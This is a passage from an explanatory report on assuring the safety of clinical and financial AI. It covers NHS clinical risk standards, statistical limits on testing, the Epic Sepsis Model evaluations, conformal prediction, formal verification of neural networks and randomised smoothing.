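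The NHS in England has required something like this for years. The standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The documents include a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. DCB0160 requires a hospital to assess the risks of using the software on its own wards, which the manufacturer cannot do for it.

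Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions (4.2 and 3.2) from 2018. NHS England concedes that they do not adequately address AI. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, all of which named AI governance as a gap, and NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* invited views on a revision until 11 September 2026. NHS bodies must currently "have regard" to the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Amendments to the law now allow a duty to comply, including for IT suppliers since February 2026, and NHS England expects future revisions to impose one.

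Two other British documents cover more of what is specific to AI. Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It divides the work into six stages, from defining the system's safety role through data, training and testing to deployment, and supplies a template argument for each. At the data stage, developers must argue that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so a sepsis model trained on few patients over 80 would need more data or a justification. The consultancy 8fold Governance reports in *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the NHS has highlighted AMLAS as a reference point. The British standard BS 30440, published in 2023, lists auditable criteria for healthcare AI, from the first idea for a product to monitoring it in use.

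The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticized safety cases, arguing that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This happened with a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

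The usual response is independent review, in which someone other than the author tries to break the argument. Banks call this "effective challenge". According to the American guidance of 2011, which made the phrase standard, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer of the credit score might rebuild it from the raw data, try a simpler model, or look for borrowers on whom it does badly. Independence alone is not enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, who let the errors through. A clinical safety officer works for the organisation whose software is under review, so a hospital would do well to find a second reviewer who can refuse approval.

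### How much evidence a target needs

Suppose the alert runs on *n* patients and leaves none unscored. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 the hospital therefore needs about 3,000 clean cases, and more if anything goes wrong:

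| Failures seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Time at 50 admissions a day | Cases needed in all to show it for a group that is 5% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 60 days | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 95 days | 94,800 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 126 days | 126,000 |

The last column matters for fairness. If patients on dialysis make up 5% of admissions, 3,000 cases without a failure include only about 150 of them, which can show at most that the failure rate for that group is below 1 in 50. Including 3,000 dialysis patients would require 60,000 admissions, which would take the hospital more than three years to collect.

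The counts apply to one fixed version of the software. Repairing a fault after a failure creates a new version, and the repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time without failure.

Sensitivity needs a different calculation, because the alert is bound to miss some patients. In the worked example, the alert caught 170 of 200 patients with sepsis. This is just enough to show that it meets the target of at least 80%, because an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch 170 or more less than 5% of the time. The alert would have failed with 169. An alert with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass a test of this size only slightly more than half the time, and the hospital needs about 370 sepsis patients to give it an 80% chance of passing. At one sepsis case a day, that takes a year. The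 same test for a group with 5% of the cases would take 20 years, so a single hospital has to pool its data with others or make a weaker claim.

All of these figures assume independent cases, and sample sizes most often mislead when that assumption fails. A model that scores each patient every 15 minutes produces 3,000 scores from about 31 patients in a day, but these are not 3,000 independent cases. Failures can also cluster by day. If the laboratory feed either works for everyone or fails for everyone, 3,000 clean admissions over 60 days amount to 60 clean days, and the upper limit is about 5% of days, not 0.1% of patients. In the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

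### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software meant to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

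Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would shorten the testing. They used data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Big faults appear before small ones, so each repair takes more testing than the one before and improves the software less.

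Systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in testing are an exception. A system that handles one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only about 16 days of testing to reach the same target. A credit score looks like such a system, since a computer could rerun a million old applications in little more than a day. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is right. The lender waits a year or two to learn who defaulted. At the hospital, a clinician who takes 20 minutes to review a record would need 1,000 hours for 3,000 records. For most predictive AI in hospitals and banks, the need to establish correct answers limits testing far more than computing time does.

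Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. If software has run for *t*₀ hours without failure and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000.

Most reliability targets for a sepsis alert or a credit score are modest enough to test. Testing can become impractical when a rare error would be catastrophic. An AI system that sets drug doses might need a rate of fatal errors below one in a million. Showing this would take about three million cases without a fatal error, or 164 years of admissions at the example hospital.

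Other authors have credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, often a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and said that nobody can prove a lower rate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied having proposed one, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They added that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt is now more about whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers can be trusted.

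### What earlier evidence can add

If testing alone is too slow, other evidence might help, such as a supplier's track record or the same product's performance elsewhere. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. The assessor estimates how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, then updates those estimates using the results. If the initial estimates are too optimistic, they can affect the conclusion more than the test results do.

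Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, develop a cautious version. The assessor states only the beliefs that strong evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable result consistent with them. Suppose that before any testing the assessor is 90% sure that the alert leaves at most 1 patient in 10,000 unscored, and has no opinion about how bad it might otherwise be. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 with probability 0.9, and just above the target of 1 in 1,000 with probability 0.1. After *n* clean cases, the confidence that the alert meets the target is

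0.9 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*)

This reaches 95% confidence after about 830 cases instead of 3,000. But an assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 3,270, slightly more than with no earlier evidence.

The saving therefore depends on justifying the 90%. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all *n* of a supplier's earlier products met a standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The supplier needs eight successes to reach 90%. Showing that each of those products had a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 cases without a failure, or 240,000 for all eight. The eight products would also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

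Earlier evidence still helps when it is specific. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied self-driving cars and found that such evidence brings a substantial benefit when the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. A proof can provide this kind of evidence for a dosing system, though it covers a formal description of the product rather than the product in use on the ward.

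*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that more failure-free testing can lower a cautious assessor's confidence when the earlier evidence is weak and the cases may be correlated. This is because a system slightly worse than its target would also produce long runs without failures if its failures come in clusters. After 60 days without a failure, a hospital can't tell whether its laboratory feed is reliable or just hasn't had a bad week yet.

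### From old data to a prospective study

Tests before release usually move from cheap and artificial to costly and realistic. Each kind can expose problems that the cheaper ones miss.

The supplier first tests the model on past cases held out from training. This gives large samples quickly, but the data often come from a few institutions, and someone may have cleaned them in ways that no live system can. For instance, a laboratory result might be labelled with the time a nurse took the sample, although the ward saw the result two hours later.

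The deployer then runs the model on its own past cases. A hospital testing a sepsis alert also chooses its threshold at this stage, and it cannot copy one from elsewhere. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold that catches 60% of cases is more than twice as high at Emory's hospitals as at Michigan's. A lender would test a credit-scoring model on its own borrowers and on loans from later years than the training data, ideally including a year of rising unemployment.

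The next step is silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. The system works on live data, but staff do not see its output. This shows whether the data arrive on time and how many alarms nurses would get. It also prevents the alarms from influencing the results. Common definitions of sepsis count a patient as a case partly because a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a visible alarm that prompts those orders can look correct even when it is wrong. The hospital should decide in advance what to do if the silent system flags a patient whom nobody is treating, because the researchers may see the flag while acting on it could still help.

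Silent running works less well for lending. A lender can run a new score beside the old one and compare their decisions, but when only the new score would accept an applicant, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid. To find out, some lenders approve a small random sample of people they would normally refuse and accept the losses.

Of these tests, only a prospective study, in which staff use the system and researchers follow the patients, measures what people do with the output. The strongest prospective studies are randomised. In a randomised trial that Tarabichi and colleagues reported in 2022, patients in an emergency department got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists received early sepsis warnings.

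There is some evidence that clinical testing before release reduces recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The raw gap probably overstates the benefit. After adjusting for other features, the researchers estimated a typical device's chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Whether a product included hardware seemed to matter more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of standalone software products.

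### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen when hospitals don't test a model on their own patients. Epic Systems developed version 1 on about 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

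Version 1 caught only 33% of sepsis cases in an outside check that University of Michigan researchers published in 2021. They used the scores the model had given 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

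Only 843 of the alarms were correct, and only 183 of those were for patients who had not already received timely antibiotics. So about one alarm in 38 was for a patient whom a prompt could have helped, which is a more useful figure for a hospital than the AUROC.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides' results differed partly because they identified sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but they considered Epic's definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

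Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input, which let it "predict" sepsis that a doctor already suspected. When a later study counted only the scores from before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*), which is no better than chance.

In 2022 Epic released version 2, which uses a different kind of model and can be trained on a hospital's own patients. Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions directly because, at their four health systems, version 1 kept running silently after version 2 took over the alarms. Version 2 had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's alarms were correct, against 7% to 14% of version 1's.

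The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in that hour until the count is back. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alarm that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of the total. Some of them were probably ill enough on arrival that staff needed no alert, but a hospital that set its target for all sepsis patients would have to count them.

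The version 2 alarms in that study were live, so they may have influenced which patients counted as having sepsis. Two Boston evaluations avoided this by running version 2 silently. At Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals, researchers trained it on about 250,000 local encounters and ran it on 198,494 new ones over five and a half months. They tested it against three official definitions of sepsis, which gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases among the same patients. Under the definition used to train the model, an alarm set to balance missed cases against false alarms caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of the flags were correct. Under the other definitions, only 6% to 7% were correct. A target such as "at least 80% sensitivity" therefore means little unless the safety case specifies the definition of sepsis.

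In their silent run at Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues tested muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after one sounds, a common remedy for excessive alarms. With muting, the AUROC calculated hour by hour fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alarms but acknowledge that it cannot make them more accurate. The Tufts result is not conclusive, because it comes from a single threshold and a version that had not been trained on local patients. But muting is part of the system, so a hospital that plans to use it should include it in the silent run.

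It is still unclear whether the alert saves lives. The Mass General Brigham team found one study suggesting that it might, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. But the researchers identified patients from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. Wong and colleagues recorded deaths but did not design their study to measure the model's effect on them. A hospital buying version 2 can therefore use their results to estimate how many alarms its nurses will get, but not how many lives the alarms will save.

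## Attaching a mathematical guarantee to a system's outputs

Testing estimates how often a system fails without changing it. Developers can also change a system's outputs, or analyse the model inside it, so that a claim about the system follows mathematically from stated assumptions. Conformal prediction and related methods limit how often the output is wrong. Formal verification proves that a rule holds for every input in a region, and randomised smoothing shows that small changes to an input cannot change the answer.

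### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the method that Hasan and colleagues used to give a set of plausible grades for diabetic eye disease. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s, and it works with any predictive model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. Suppose an eye clinic wants such sets to contain the true grade, from 0 to 4, for 90% of patients. The allowed error rate, α, is then 0.1. The clinic would take these steps:

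1. Hold back *n* photographs with known grades, say 1,000, that the model never saw in training.
2. Score how badly the model fits each one. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true grade, so a confident correct answer scores near 0 and a confident wrong one near 1.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the clinic uses the 901st smallest score as its cut-off.
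4. For a new patient, work out the score that each of the five grades would have if it were the true one, and include every grade whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 901st score is 0.82, the set contains every grade that the model gives a probability of at least 18%. For a clear photograph with 96% on grade 0, the set contains only that grade. For a blurred one with 45% on grade 2 and 35% on grade 3, it contains both.

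The guarantee follows from exchangeability. The set contains the new patient's true grade exactly when the score of that grade is no higher than the 901st. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 1,000 held-back ones, the new score is equally likely to land in any of 1,001 positions: below all the old scores, between any two neighbours, or above them all. In 901 of those positions it is no higher than the cut-off, so the coverage is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The 900th score would have given 900/1,001, or 89.9%, which is why the rule uses *n* + 1 instead of *n*. (If some scores are tied, coverage can only be higher.)

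The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model has high scores on the held-back cases, which raises the cut-off and produces larger sets. A useless model's sets contain so many grades that a doctor learns nothing from them. A clinic comparing two products with the same coverage should therefore compare the sizes of their sets.

The 90% is also an average over many possible sets of held-back photographs. A clinic normally has only one such set, and the clinic's actual coverage depends on which 1,000 photographs are in it. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 901 and 100, so it usually lies between about 88% and 92%. With only 100 photographs, the range is roughly 84% to 96%. A clinic that wants to be 95% confident that its own coverage is at least 90% can use a stricter cut-off, at about the 916th score instead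 of the 901st, but its prediction sets will be slightly larger.

The method also works for predicted amounts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the gap between the predicted and true values as the score. Suppose a lender predicts how much it will recover from each defaulted loan, and the 901st smallest gap among 1,000 past loans is £1,200. Each prediction then gets a margin of £1,200 either way. This margin is the same for every borrower, so it is needlessly wide for predictable loans and too narrow for unusual ones. Dividing each gap by the model's estimate of its uncertainty makes the margin vary from loan to loan. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) scales its intervals this way for a model that ranks shares.

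### Coverage for the patients who matter

High overall coverage can be useless when the outcome is rare. In the sepsis example, 98% of patients do not develop sepsis, so a program that answered "no sepsis" for everyone would have 98% coverage and miss every case. The hospital needs high coverage among the patients who do have sepsis.

To guarantee that the system catches at least 90% of sepsis cases on average, the hospital runs the procedure on sepsis patients alone. With 200 held-back sepsis cases, the cut-off is the 181st smallest score. The system includes "sepsis" in a new patient's set, and sounds an alarm, whenever the score for sepsis is at or below that cut-off. With only 200 cases, the share that one hospital actually catches could easily be anywhere from 86% to 94%. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. The alert in the worked example already produces 980 false alarms at a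 sensitivity of 85%, and a cut-off that catches more cases will produce more.

The hospital can do the same for groups of patients, such as those on dialysis, if it holds back enough cases from each. If 1,000 held-back patients include only 50 on dialysis, the coverage for that group could range from about 82% to 98%. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a guarantee for each individual patient is impossible without further assumptions.

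### Choosing which error to limit

Coverage treats every answer as right or wrong, but some errors are a matter of degree. Software that outlines a tumour on a scan may miss 2% of it or 60%. Conformal risk control limits the average value of an error measure that the user chooses, such as the share of the tumour missed.

Outlining software typically gives each pixel a probability of being tumour and marks the pixels above a threshold. Lowering the threshold marks more pixels, so it can only reduce the share missed. The developer tries a range of thresholds on *n* held-back scans, calculates the average share missed at each, and picks the highest threshold for which

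(*n* × average loss + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here the loss is the share of the tumour missed, and *B* is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when the whole tumour is missed. With 1,000 held-back scans and a limit of 10%, the average share missed on those scans can be at most 9.91%.

The extra *B* is the largest loss the new scan could have, so the average over all 1,001 scans stays within 10% whatever the new scan's loss turns out to be. If the scans are exchangeable, any of them could equally well have been the new one, so the expected loss on the new scan is also at most 10%. The method also assumes that making the output more cautious never increases the loss. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) uses this rule as its starting point for controlling missed pixels.

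The value of a guarantee depends on which error it limits. An average of 10% missed could mean that the software misses a tenth of every tumour, or that it outlines nine tumours perfectly and overlooks the tenth, which is much worse for that patient. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) describes an earlier study that tried to limit both kinds of error on PET/CT scans, which combine a map of the body's activity with an X-ray image of its structure. The researchers could certify a limit on the missed volume of tumour, but not on whole tumours missed, because changing the threshold could not recover a tumour that the network had given no sign of. A cancer clinic that reads "at most 10% missed" on a product should therefore ask whether the figure refers to tumour volume or to whole tumours.

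Other researchers have limited errors closer to what clinicians worry about. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) limits the average share of lung nodules that software misses in each scan, which guarantees a minimum sensitivity. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) applies the method to radiotherapy, where physicists check that a machine can deliver a treatment plan accurately. A plan passes if at least 95% of the measured points match the planned dose closely enough. The software predicts a range for this percentage, and the guarantee limits how often a bad plan looks safe because the whole range is above 95% but the true figure is below it.

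Limiting missed tumour usually increases false positives, because a cautious threshold also marks healthy tissue. Developers can reduce this effect by training the model with the guarantee in mind. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) retrained an existing tumour-outlining model so that it would do well after the threshold was set. Across the limits tested, this cut the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, with the same guarantee on missed tumour.

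### Passing unsure cases to a person

A system can also abstain, answering only when it is confident and passing the other cases to a person. The natural guarantee then covers the cases it answers, for example that no more than 5% of those answers are wrong.

Conformal risk control cannot provide this, because the error rate among answered cases need not fall steadily as the system becomes more selective. Angelopoulos and Bates use a more careful method. For each confidence cut-off, the developer counts the held-back cases that the system would answer and how many of those answers are wrong, then calculates a 95% upper limit on the true error rate. Starting from the strictest cut-off, the developer relaxes it step by step and stops before the upper limit goes above the target. Suppose the eye clinic does this with 1,000 photographs and a target of 5%:

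| Confidence needed to answer | Photographs answered | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | Upper limit on true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 85% | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 5.6% |

The clinic would set the cut-off at 90%. Half the photographs would then go to a doctor, even though the software made mistakes on only 4% of them at the looser cut-off of 85%. With more held-back photographs, the upper limit would be closer to the observed error rate, and the clinic might be able to let the software answer 600.

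The doctor's half contains the harder photographs, so the software probably saves less than half of the doctor's time. The guarantee also covers only the software's answers. If doctors are wrong on 10% of the photographs that reach them, the clinic could be wrong on up to 7.5% of all photographs.

The 90% coverage guarantee applies to all conformal sets taken together, so sets with a single answer may be right less than 90% of the time. This matters if a hospital acts on single-answer sets and sends the rest to a doctor. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients get one grade and 300 get two or more. About 100 sets will miss the true grade, and if all of them are single-grade sets, only 600 of the 700 single answers are right, or about 86%.

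A system can also abstain on unusual inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe one that refuses inputs unlike the held-back ones and gives a conformal set for the rest. They set it to refuse no more than 5% of normal inputs and to cover the true answer in 90% of the cases it accepts. The 5% limits unnecessary refusals, but the method doesn't guarantee how many truly unusual inputs the system will catch.

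### Limits on trading losses

In the Basel test, a bank's value at risk is the daily loss limit that should be exceeded on only 1% of days. A bank could set this limit by conformal prediction, using past losses as scores. With 250 trading days, the limit is the 249th smallest loss, which is the second-largest of the year. The true daily chance of exceeding it is probably between 0.1% and 1.9%. At the upper end, the bank should expect nearly five exceedances a year, close to the number that triggers the Basel capital surcharge.

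Using more days would narrow this range, but trading days are not exchangeable, since calm and turbulent days come in runs. One solution is to adjust the limit as results come in. After a day on which the loss exceeds the limit, the method tightens its error setting by 99 small steps, and after each day without an exceedance it loosens the setting by one step. The setting cannot drift in one direction indefinitely, so in the long run there are about 99 days within the limit for each exceedance, however the market behaves. But this guarantees little about any particular month. The limit rises only after a loss has exceeded it, so several exceedances could come close together at the start of a crisis.

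*Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) takes a different approach to limits for whole portfolios. It gives more weight to past days on which the market was in a similar state to today's, so the limit can rise before the losses arrive. The price is that it loses the long-run guarantee for arbitrary changes in the market. If I were choosing for a bank, the sensible course would be

 to run both and investigate whenever they disagree sharply.

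A bank that uses a prediction interval to set a loss limit also has to check that the guarantee applies to the loss side. An earlier method built a two-sided 90% interval for the day's return and used its lower end as the limit. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) points out that such an interval guarantees only the total miss rate. All the misses could be large losses, in which case the bank would exceed its limit on 10% of days rather than the intended 5%. The paper sets a separate guarantee for each side. In a simulation with bell-curve shocks, its intervals had 95.0% coverage on each side, against 94.9% for a benchmark method, and were only about 1% wider. This is an easy test, because real returns have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

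### Proving a rule for every input

The methods so far limit how often errors happen. Formal verification can prove that a particular kind of error never happens for any input in a stated region. For example, a lender may want to show that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score, where higher means safer. Testing cannot prove this, because 20 inputs with ten possible values each give 10^20 possible applicants, which is too many to test.

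A toy network shows how a proof works. It has two inputs, income and debt, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and two units. Each unit calculates a sum and passes it on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero:

- Unit A calculates income − debt + 0.5.
- Unit B calculates income − debt.
- The score is 2 × A − B.

The verifier starts with the range of the inputs and calculates the range of each later value in the network. The sum in A must lie between −0.5 and 1.5, and the sum in B between −1 and 1. Negative sums become zero, so A outputs a value between 0 and 1.5 and B a value between 0 and 1. The score must therefore lie between −1 and 3. These bounds are correct but wider than the true range of 0 to 2, because the calculation treats A and B as unrelated, although both depend on the same applicant.

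The same problem affects the rule about income. A small rise in income raises the score by twice the rise if A is active (its sum is positive), and lowers it by the amount of the rise if B is active. Because the verifier treats the units as unrelated, it can show only that the effect is between −1 and +2 times the rise, so it can't rule out a fall in the score.

So the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If B is inactive, the effect is 0 or +2. If B is active, income is greater than debt, so the sum in A is above 0.5 and A is active too. The effect is then +1. The effect is never negative, so the rule holds for every applicant whose income and debt are in the stated range.

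Real verifiers do much the same on a larger scale, and the splitting is called "branch and bound". The best ones use linear bounds written in terms of the inputs instead of plain ranges, which preserves some of the connection between units. This can reduce the number of splits needed. Each split can double the work, so 30 undecided units could mean over a billion cases.

### How large a network can be verified

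Verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Counterexamples are useful too. For a lender, one would be a specific applicant whose score falls when their income rises.

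The smallest network had about 100 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and the largest had 138 million. They included plain layered networks, image networks and small versions of the transformer, the design used in chatbots. The table gives some examples and the time each tool had per problem.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | About 2 minutes |
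| Sorting sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Classifying images into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 | About 20 minutes on average |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs it must cover as well as the size of the network. Some of the problems on the 138-million-parameter network changed only a single pixel. Most image problems involve checking whether the answer stays the same when the image changes very slightly, whereas the lender's rule covers every possible applicant. A credit score with a few dozen inputs looks more like the aircraft network than the image networks, so a proof is probably feasible if the score comes from a small neural network.

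The 2026 competition included rules like the lender's. Its secondary track had 50 problems of this kind on 31 networks related to aircraft collision warnings, and a new file format lets a problem compare several runs of the same network. Another set of problems, from Collins Aerospace, tests a similar rule on software that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, but only near particular data points, with shifts of 5% to 20%. A lender offered a proof should check whether it holds only near one applicant's data, since such a proof does not cover the next applicant.

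Verifiers are software and can be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool, and 955 from an early-stage tool with a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that a bank would not have to trust the verifier.

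Making a network easier to verify often makes it less accurate. One set of competition problems used image classifiers trained for provable stability. On a standard test with ten categories of small images, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, but could be proved both correct and stable on only 66.0%. When the permitted change to each pixel was four times as large, a similar network classified 57.2% correctly and could be proved both correct and stable on 35.5%. With about 17 minutes per problem, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems from this set.

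Formal verification has been applied to medical text only in a limited way. One set of competition problems includes a small network that classifies sentences from a dataset about harmful advice from medical chatbots. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated many rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The task is to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same class. Such a network could screen messages before they reach a larger chatbot. The proof covers any rewording that lands inside the box, but a patient's phrasing may land outside it. The proof also does not cover the chatbot's replies.

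### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that small changes to an input do not change the answer, and it takes less computation than formal verification. It treats the model as a black box, so it can handle networks too large to verify formally. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines this as turning the original classifier into a smoothed one, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier.

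The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let *p*₁ be a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and *p*₂ an upper limit on the share that get the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the change to the input is smaller than

*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius *r* is 0.64.

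The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar inputs overlap heavily. Moving the input by a distance *d* can lower Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) by at most *d*/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) by at most the same amount. The runner-up can match the top class only when these changes close the gap between the two values, which requires a distance of at least *r*.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. On a photograph with about 150,000 values, each scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 64% of its range if no others change, or all of them to change equally by less than half a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee therefore covers a subtle, deliberate alteration to a scan, but not a different scanner, a rotated image or a patient who has moved. It also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a model can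 be consistently wrong. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns against reading too much into such certificates.

Nobody can calculate *p*₁ and *p*₂ exactly, so the system estimates them from samples. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image in its experiments and accepts a 0.1% risk that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same answer, the lower limit on *p*₁ would be about 99.93%, and with σ = 0.5 the radius could not exceed about 1.6.

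Running the model that many times for each scan takes a lot of computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the model's output probabilities. This cut the computation per image nearly tenfold on standard image collections and made certification up to 494 times faster on small, low-power computers.

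Smoothing also reduces accuracy. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, an ordinary model does badly on noisy inputs, so its smoothed version does too. Developers usually train the model on noisy images to address this, but that can lower its accuracy on clean ones. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more detail. This is a particular concern in medicine, where the important detail may be a faint spot a few pixels wide.

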